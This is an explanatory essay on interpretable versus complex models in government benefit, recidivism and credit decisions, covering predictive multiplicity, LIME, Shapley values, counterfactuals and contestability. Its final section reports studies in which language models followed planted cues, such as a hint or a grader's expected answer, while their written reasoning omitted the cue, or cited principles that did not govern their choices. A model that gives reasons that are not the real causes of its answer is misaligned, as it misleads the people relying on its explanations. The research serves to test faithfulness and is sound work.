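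The gains from complex models are largest over linear models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 reached an average AUC of 0.764 and CatBoost 0.750. On six of the larger datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, TabPFN-3 reached 0.783 and logistic regression, a linear model, 0.716. However, logistic regression predicted the overall default rate almost perfectly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. An agency using TabPFN-3 to flag claims above a fixed probability would have to correct that bias first.

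Neither of these studies of pretrained models included EBMs. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested one on data from a large health survey. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. These differences are well within the 0.005 margin that the researchers had chosen in advance. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

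The gap has therefore widened for simple linear formulas, especially where data are scarce. There is little sign that it has widened for additive models on the kind of large tables that government agencies hold, although the only direct comparison with pretrained models comes from one survey. An agency also has to try several interpretable models, because it cannot tell beforehand which will do best. Across 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks, Billa and colleagues found EBMs slightly ahead but no stable ranking.

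*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) also aims to make pretrained models easier to inspect. It changes the model's last step so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the changed models were about as accurate as existing pretrained models. A caseworker could see which past claims counted most towards a score, but not how the network worked out which claims were similar.

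Catalonia's prison system has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. An outside audit recommended replacing its model with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled data on 17,542 releases and tested alternatives on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. A simple points score reached 70.0% and CatBoost 70.7%. The model in use, also a fairly simple formula, reached 55.3% and missed 84% of reoffenders. The new models learned from a much larger and more recent dataset, which probably contributed far more to their better results than their complexity did.

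### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. Researchers call the full collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A model belongs to the set if

its error ≤ the best model's error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance that the analyst chooses.

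Sets of models with nearly the best achievable accuracy tend to be large when outcomes are hard to predict. Whether a benefit claim contains an error, for example, depends on things no database records, such as a lost payslip or a misunderstood form. No model can therefore get close to perfect accuracy, and many different models do about equally well. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adds that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no accurate model is interpretable. A large set makes that conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out, so someone still has to search for an interpretable model.

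For the affected person, multiplicity is less welcome. Suppose the benefits agency's analysts find a formula that ignores address changes and is just as accurate overall:

log-odds = −3 + 0.15 × (months since last income report) + 0.004 × (income mismatch in euros)

For claim 48213 this gives −3 + 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, a probability of 0.38. That is below the 0.4 threshold, so the agency would not have flagged the claim. Other claimants would lose by the change:

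| Claimant | Months | Address changes | Mismatch | Current formula | Two-input formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 48213 | 10 | 2 | 250 euros | 0.50, flag | 0.38, no flag |
| Another claimant | 12 | 0 | 250 euros | 0.31, no flag | 0.45, flag |

The agency can explain truthfully that two address changes added 1 to the claimant's score. But that explains only why this formula flagged the claim, and not why the agency uses this formula when an equally good one would have left the claimant alone. A decision log cannot answer that question either, unless the agency recorded why it chose the model. (Once the wrong wage record is corrected, neither formula flags the claim.)

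Singh and Castillo compared 78 points-based scores of similar accuracy and fairness. Two scores picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, even though their weights differed widely. All 78 agreed for only about 70% of people. Among the other 30%, the average disagreement was about equal to a split of 64 scores against 14. Most of these people were close to the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups.

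### What an agency should do about the disagreement

The agency should look for conflicting predictions among models before using one. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes a practical method of training many models on varied samples of the data, with different settings and random starting points, and keeping those that are accurate enough. The agency can then count how many of them give conflicting predictions for each person.

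The agency should also choose between equally good models for reasons it can defend. If the two-input formula is just as accurate, both overall and for every relevant group, it is the better choice because it needs less personal data, doesn't count a lawful house move against anyone and is easier to explain in a letter. The agency should write those reasons down, because otherwise people could later suspect it of picking whichever model flagged the people it wanted to investigate.

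With that choice, whether the other claimant in the table is flagged still depends on the formula. One remedy is to average the two formulas, which gives weights of 0.125 for months, 0.25 for address changes and 0.004 for the mismatch. The averaged formula is no harder to read. It gives claim 48213 a score of −0.25, a probability of 0.44, so the claim stays flagged, but the score doesn't show that the two formulas disagreed. Picking a formula at random for each claim would be even-handed, but few people would accept random selection as a reason for a flag.

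Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk estimate from any of the models, because they hold that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with a single points score, this rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Adding models can make the rule more lenient but never stricter, so an institution would have to fix the list of models in advance.

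A benefits agency has a less drastic option because a flag only has to open a review. When good models disagree, a caseworker could compare the source records before anyone changes the payment, and the log could store both models' scores. If the caseworker finds no error, the claimant should keep the money. If a score triggers a penalty without this check, the lowest-risk rule is more appropriate.

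### The case for complex models

Most of this evidence comes from tables of named inputs. Deep learning is far ahead on text and images, as Baesens and colleagues note. A points score cannot transcribe a telephone call, for example. An agency can sometimes combine the two kinds of model. A neural network could read the employer, month and amount from a scanned payslip, the claimant could be given a chance to check them, and a simple formula could then use them. This doesn't help when the judgement depends on the whole text, as in assessing an asylum interview.

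Simple models may also be easier to manipulate. A claimant who knows the benefits formula could lower their score by filing a false income report every month, which would keep the time since their last report at zero. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who try to improve their score do what the institution wants. This is true of honest income reports, which give the agency fresher data, but not of false ones. The income mismatch is harder to manipulate because the employer supplies half of the data. Agencies facing organised fraud have a reason to keep some weights or thresholds confidential, but they can do this without using an opaque model.

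A model can be readable and still use bad inputs. Rudin mentions a 1928 score for parole violations that gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Such a variable is easy to spot in a readable model, but somebody still has to object to it and have the power to remove it. Only experiments with people can show how well officials and claimants use what they can read.

The most serious objection is that a small loss of accuracy can affect many people. If an agency scores a million claims a year, a drop of one percentage point produces 10,000 more wrong results. In the Catalan test, the points score missed about 27 more reoffenders than CatBoost but wrongly labelled about 48 fewer non-reoffenders. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) estimated the effect on programmes that look for people in need. Replacing CatBoost with a four-level tree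 reduced the fit of the predictions by 5% and the value of the programme by 1% to 8%. A programme could make up the loss by screening more people, so officials can compare the price of extra screening with the price of running the complex model.

Rudin suggests two rules for such choices. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule suits government better, because agencies would have to compare the models without assuming the result. It would also add a test to the US federal preference for more explainable models, which now has none. The benefits agency would have to publish both error rates, and people could then debate whether the difference justifies using a score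 that no claimant can check.

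## What mathematics shows about explanations added afterwards

If an agency keeps a complex model, it can still run a separate program that explains each output afterwards. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals. They submit inputs to the model and read the results, so an agency can use them on a deep network as well as on a formula. The benefits formula is a good test case because anyone can check the explanation against it.

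### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes thousands of altered copies of one case, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. It looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The weight π(z) = exp(−distance²/σ²) makes a copy count less the further it is from the original case, and the analyst chooses the width σ. For claim 48213, one copy might have 8 months and a mismatch of 300 euros. The weights in the fitted formula are the explanation.

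Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no simple formula will fit a model that bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. The copies are also random, so two runs can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. The result is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. The share of input i is

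φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values in S are known. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in expected output when input i is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Three inputs form 8 groups, but 30 form more than a billion, so software usually approximates the sum.

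For a linear formula with unrelated inputs, the sum shrinks to the input's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the average benefit claim has 4 months since the last income report, one address change and a mismatch of 50 euros. Its log-odds are −3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = −1.9, a probability of 13%. For claim 48213, the contributions are:

- months: 0.1 × (10 − 4) = +0.6
- address changes: 0.5 × (2 − 1) = +0.5
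- income mismatch: 0.004 × (250 − 50) = +0.8

Added to −1.9, they give the claim's log-odds of 0.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine three desirable properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. But Shapley values average over the orders in which inputs can be added, and this can hide how inputs interact. Suppose a network adds 0.4 to the score for the mismatch alone, nothing for the address changes alone, and a total of 1.6 for both together. The address changes add 0 if they come first and 1.2 if they come after the mismatch, so their Shapley value is 0.6, even though removing them from this claim would lower the score by 1.2.

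Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and the EU's Court of Justice later suggested that a similar kind of statement could satisfy the GDPR. To find one, a program searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

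distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the actual case. For claim 48213, any of these changes would have removed the flag:

- one address change instead of two, which gives a probability of 0.38
- a mismatch of 148 euros or less instead of 250
- an income report 5 months ago instead of 10 (with 6 months, the probability is 0.401, just above the threshold)

Which change is smallest depends on how the program compares euros with house moves. Cutting the mismatch by 102 euros is the smaller change if the program treats 200 euros as equivalent to one move, but one fewer move is the smaller change if it treats 50 euros as equivalent. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals can be true at once and suggest that giving people more than one may be more helpful.

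Not every counterfactual is useful advice. The claimant cannot undo a house move but can file a new income report, which resets the months since the last report to zero. If the mismatch stays the same, this lowers the probability to 0.27, but a new report could change the mismatch too.

### Why correct explanations can differ

Feature attributions add up to the difference between an output and a reference output. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference is typically the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline case. The table shows the attributions for claim 48213 with three baselines.

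| Baseline claim | Baseline log-odds | Months | Address changes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim: 4 months, 1 change, 50 euros | −1.9 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Zero on every input | −3.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Average among people who moved twice: 4 months, 2 changes, 50 euros | −1.4 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.8 |

Every row adds up correctly, but the address changes account for a third of the rise from one baseline and none of it from another. Even so, one fewer move would remove the flag whichever baseline the agency picks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and list ten items to report. At a minimum, a letter that says the mismatch "added 0.8" should say what the agency compared the claim with.

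A program must also choose how to calculate the expected output when an input is unknown. It can fill in values from any other claim, or only from claims that match the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only if the inputs are independent.

Suppose the agency's files also record whether a claimant rents their home. The formula doesn't use this, but renters average 1.6 address changes instead of 1. If the program uses only matching claims, learning that the claimant rents raises the expected log-odds by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Learning about the two address changes then adds 0.2. In the opposite order, the address changes add 0.5 and renting adds nothing. If renting is unrelated to the other inputs, averaging over the orders gives renting +0.15 and the address changes +0.35. The letter would list renting as a reason for the flag, even though the formula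 doesn't use it.

Filling the gap with values from any claim avoids this mistake but can create impossible cases, such as a person who has recently changed address twice and has lived in the same home for ten years. Such cases do not appear in a network's training data, so its output for them may mean little.

Different explanation methods therefore often disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relationship. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but a claimant who receives one list of reasons cannot know that. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations can also be designed to mislead.

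### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. Its main theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

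Suppose a claimant wants to know whether a slightly more recent income report would have lowered the score. Someone who has only the attribution must choose between "yes" and "no". For sufficiently flexible models, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is "yes", and specificity is the guaranteed rate when it is "no". A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off.

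A model with a single input shows why, because completeness then leaves only one possible attribution, the output minus the average output. For example, two networks could score claims using only the number of months since the last report. If both give log-odds of 0 at 10 months and −1.9 on average, both attributions are +1.9. But if the first network's score is still rising at 10 months, while the second's peaked at 9 and is falling, a report one month more recent would have lowered the first score and raised the second.

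This worst-case result does not apply to linear models such as the benefits formula, and it does not mean that attributions always mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in ordinary cases. In a simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested 20 cases per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which way to change an input and whether the output depended on it. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

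The proposed remedy is to define the question and then query the model directly. To find out whether an earlier report would have helped, the agency can rerun the claim with reporting delays of 9, 8 and 7 months. A counterfactual search also queries the model directly, so it is more reliable than a Shapley value for this kind of question.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof of a different limit. A ranking of inputs by their importance across a whole dataset cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. One training run can produce a model that relies more on income, and another run, from a different random starting point, can produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to place one input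 above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, but a faithful ranking has to reverse the order from one model to the other.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models cut reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable inputs were then reported as tied. The average is useful for general statements such as "the system relies mainly on income". It is less suitable for an individual letter, because only one model flagged claim 48213 and the average would also describe 24 others that the agency did not use.

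### Recourse, contestability and errors nearby

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help someone get a wrong decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trace this to the difference between recourse and contestability. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision was right. For example, a borrower who is refused a loan and then pays off other debts becomes more likely to repay, so both the decision and the facts behind it change. Someone contesting a decision believes it was wrong from the start and needs evidence to overturn it.

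They also separate two ways of being wrong. Suppose only 30% of all claims with 10 months, two address changes and a 250-euro mismatch really contain an error. The formula's estimate of 50% is then too high, and the inputs do not justify a flag at a threshold of 40%. The flag is wrong in this sense even if this particular claim happens to contain an error. Conversely, the inputs might justify a flag on a claim that turns out to be correct. From these ideas they build four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

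| Level | What it means for a flagged claim | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The claim contains no error | Relevant evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The true input values do not justify a flag | Wrong recorded values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The system makes the wrong decision on this claim or a similar one | A counterfactual or rule that conflicts with a sound expectation |
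| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for this claim or a similar one | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound expectation |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common post-hoc explanations reach only the lower two levels. They illustrate this with public data on German borrowers. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also found that asking for more made approval more likely. This looks absurd, but it proves only that at least one of the two decisions is wrong. Perhaps the applicant deserved the loan, or perhaps the model would have been wrong to approve the larger one. (The model was a decision tree that they allowed to overfit. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so the example illustrates the logic and not how often this happens.)

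The proof uses a simple model. Each applicant has a value x between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The lender wants to approve anyone above 0.5, but its model estimates the probability as 2x in the lower half and 2 − 2x in the upper half. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. A counterfactual reveals that these similar people receive different decisions. The refusal is correct and the loan is the error, because both applicants' true probabilities are below 0.5.

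The same model shows the limits of LIME. Around x = 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The model is inaccurate there, yet it makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of that point. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a short rule sufficient for the model's decision. If the rule conflicts with a valid reason for deciding the other way, the model must be wrong in cases where both apply, but the person's own case may not be one of them.

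### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity. Suppose 70 of 100 equally well-supported models flag a claim. If the claim should be flagged, 30% of the models are wrong, and if it should not, 70% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this claim.

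A decision should also be overturned if the person proves that the recorded input values are wrong and the model gives a different decision with the right ones. Claim 48213 is an example, because its true mismatch of 0 gives a probability of 0.27 and no flag.

A person can also present overruling evidence, which is relevant information that the model does not take as input. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and the document's version history. A benefits claimant with a real 250-euro mismatch might show that the employer had repaid travel costs, which do not count as income. A theorem supports the use of such evidence by showing that the best possible model with more information makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than the best possible model with less.

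Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much their results vary between comparable models and which personal data the system used. They also recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative values and submit further evidence. They argue that the GDPR may already support these rights, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest a decision. But Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions.

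The three grounds are not equally strong. The bound from predictive multiplicity can never exceed 50%, and it describes a randomly chosen model rather than the particular flag. If 70 out of 100 models flag a claim, the disagreement of the other 30 is a good reason to review the file again, but it hardly justifies reversing the decision without that review.

A claimant who argues from wrong data assumes that the model produces correct decisions when given the right inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an agency could deny this only by questioning its own model. Their reply is persuasive, but the claimant has to accept the model to attack the data. A claimant who argues from multiplicity instead assumes that the data are right.

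The theorem about extra evidence concerns averages and ideal models, so it cannot decide an individual case. It also assumes that the extra information is available for everyone. In an appeal, however, people choose what to submit, and someone who did conceal income also wants the flag removed. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they assume shared interests and leave adversarial disputes for later work. An official would still have to judge whether the travel receipts are genuine.

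The paper's claim about Anchors also needs a qualification. If a valid rule covers a person's case and requires the opposite decision, the decision is wrong for that person, not just for some nearby case. The paper's counterexample avoids this because the person in it falls outside the rule. But anyone the rule does cover can prove the error from the rule and the decision alone, so the explanation adds little.

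Two features of government weaken the analogy with lending. A lender can't yet know whether a borrower will repay, but a caseworker can often check now whether a benefit claim contains an error, so the top level of contestability is easier to reach. Also, under the framework the affected person must prove the error, whereas a court can find an agency's reasons inadequate without deciding that the result was wrong. An explanation that exposes an absurd pattern could therefore count for more in such a case than in a dispute with a bank.

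### Which failures counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026). They distinguish evidence enough to overturn a decision from evidence enough to trigger a review, and count a decision as contestable if the evidence shows a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the borrower who should have asked for 38 more has a good case. Freiesleben and colleagues could agree, since they accept that nearby errors may be a starting point for contestation.

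Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues left out because they considered only factual errors. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected job applicant can demand a review after learning that the model would have selected them had only their race been different. But the applicant needs the right counterfactual, because changing only race or only sex might make no difference while changing both would. With 3 protected characteristics there are 7 combinations to test, and with 10 there are 1,023. A test that changes only race would also find nothing if the model has no input for race but uses postcode as a substitute.

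A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it does not fit. Huang and Grote imagine a system that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets often lack iron. The man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" reveals the pattern the system used, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it is wrong for him.

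Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient for revealing errors in data or calculation. The agency could truthfully tell the claimant that a mismatch of 148 euros or less would have avoided the flag, and the claimant may then realise that there should be no mismatch at all. But it could just as truthfully say that one fewer address change would have avoided the flag, which gives no hint of the error. Showing people their recorded data is simpler and does not depend on which counterfactual the program selects.

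Huang and Grote propose letting people choose several questions to put to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the field. But every answer reveals something about the system. If the answers included exact probabilities, someone could work out the constant and all three weights in the benefits formula from four well-chosen queries. This is a problem if fraud investigators need to keep the formula secret, but not if the agency publishes it. Huang and Grote also limit their analysis to fully automated decisions. Where an official makes the final decision, a claimant would also need to know how that official used the score.

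### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

An agency still has to choose a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted the ratings by what they think each article of the Act requires. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, scored 0.67 and LIME 0.40. LIME and DiCE both received the lowest rating for stability because their results can change from one run to the next.

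The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores only compare these ten methods and do not prove legal compliance. The weights also depend on reading Article 86 as requiring a faithful and stable account of the model, although the article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

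SHAP's top rating for faithfulness and the result of Bilodeau and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Shapley values can correctly divide the gap between an output and the average output among the inputs, yet still be a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed. An engineer documenting a system may want to know how the gap is divided, but a claimant deciding whether to file a new income report needs to know what the change would do.

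### What partial explanations are still good for

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept these limits and argue that an explanation can be useful without serving every purpose. A person who accepts the decision but wants a different one next time can use a counterfactual without understanding the model. The agency can also check a counterfactual by rerunning the model, whereas nobody can observe an input's "true" share to compare with its Shapley value.

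The advice holds only while the model stays the same. Under the earlier refitted formula, with weights of 0.7 for address changes and 0.003 for the mismatch, a claim with 10 months, two address changes and a mismatch of 148 euros would have a probability of 0.46. The agency would flag it despite its earlier letter. A counterfactual should therefore include the model version and the date until which the agency will honour it.

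The case for using explanations in debugging is stronger, because a developer is looking for errors wherever they occur. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", which the accuracy figure had not revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

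Auditors can use explanations in the same way. If attributions for thousands of flagged claims showed that the income mismatch was the main factor for new claims, an auditor would have a reason to examine the matching program, which might be using wages from the wrong month, as it did for claim 48213. The auditor would not need the attributions as proof, because the source records would show which mismatches were real.

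## What tests show about language models and agents

LIME and Shapley values start from a list of inputs, such as months, house moves and euros. A case file of letters and notes has no such list, but a language model can read the file and write out reasons for its answer. Suppose the invented benefits agency replaces its formula with such a model, which reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to flag the claim. If the written reasons were the ones that actually led to the recommendation, the agency could put them straight into its letter.

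### Why the reasons may not be the causes

A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, by predicting text. Reasons generated after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. Many current models generate their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and this reasoning can influence the answer because it becomes part of the input. But the model still has the whole case file as input too, so a detail in the file can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

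*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model combined a rough lookup, of the kind "add something near 36 to something near 60", with features that calculate a sum. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Both methods give 95, so a reader cannot tell from the answer which one the model used.

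In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a false hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps of working that ended at 4. A trace of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, using an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It doesn't have to list every computation. If an income mismatch and a house move were equally important in flagging a file, an explanation that mentions only the mismatch is incomplete. If deleting the house move from the file wouldn't affect the flag, the move is irrelevant as a reason, even if it sounds sensible.

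Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning without checking that it matches the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought and found that 217 treated the written reasoning as a true account of that computation.

### Planting a cue

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, so researchers test it. They give the model a question and record its answer. They then add a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and ask the question again. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

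The benefits agency could do the same with old files. It could add a note that a previous caseworker suspected the claimant, then run the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, because a language model's output varies. If the model flagged the claim 18 times with the note and 5 times without it, the note clearly affected the result. If none of the 18 explanations mentioned the note, the agency could not use them as reasons for flagging the claim.

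*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a cue test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong answer, in 41,832 runs. One kind of cue only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. With the other five, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their written reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases.

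| Cue added to the question | Times the answer switched | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

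The cues with the lowest rates also most resemble the contents of an ordinary case file, which often includes an earlier decision and a senior colleague's opinion.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 69.7% when another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, and 82.6% with a second method that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young's cues were more explicit, the judging was broader, and the model may have changed between the two experiments. An agency therefore cannot apply a published rate to its own system and has to run the test on its own files.

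*Lie to Me* assessed the models' reasoning, which users may never see. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared that reasoning with the visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a cue 819 times and never mentioned it in the visible answer.

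Keyword matching is a crude measure, and the task was to choose between four options, not to give reasons. Prompting for full reasons would probably produce fuller answers. Still, a letter based only on the visible answer could omit an influence mentioned in the model's reasoning. The agency should store both the answer and the reasoning, if it can get them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that developers may be reluctant to release full reasoning because competitors could train models on it.

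*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the cue into the model's own reasoning instead of the question, for example as an argument for leaving Einstein out of an answer. It then checks whether the model discloses the cue's influence.

### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that cue tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short account of a large computation must leave things out. Their cue test on three small models classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the cue.

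Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the professor's opinion was close to 90%. When the cue was a data tag or a visual mark, extra responses made little difference. They conclude that some omissions are a matter of selection, while others may be genuine unfaithfulness.

A missing cue does not make the rest of the reasoning false, but that does little to help a benefits claimant, who receives one letter, not 16. If an old note changed the recommendation and the letter discusses only income, the claimant will gather payslips and not challenge the note.

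Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that gives credit for what an explanation does reveal. A good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

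(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that other models lack.

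But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle it had cited was clear and respectable but did not govern its choice, which the researchers could discover only by running the second case.

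### Whether newer models do better

In the two model families where *Lie to Me* allows a comparison, the newer model acknowledged the cue more often. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Size explained very little of the variation across all 12 models. Mayne and colleagues found that tiny models gave misleading explanations most often, at rates of up to 15%. The rates for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all between about 6% and 9%, and the larger ones had no clear advantage.

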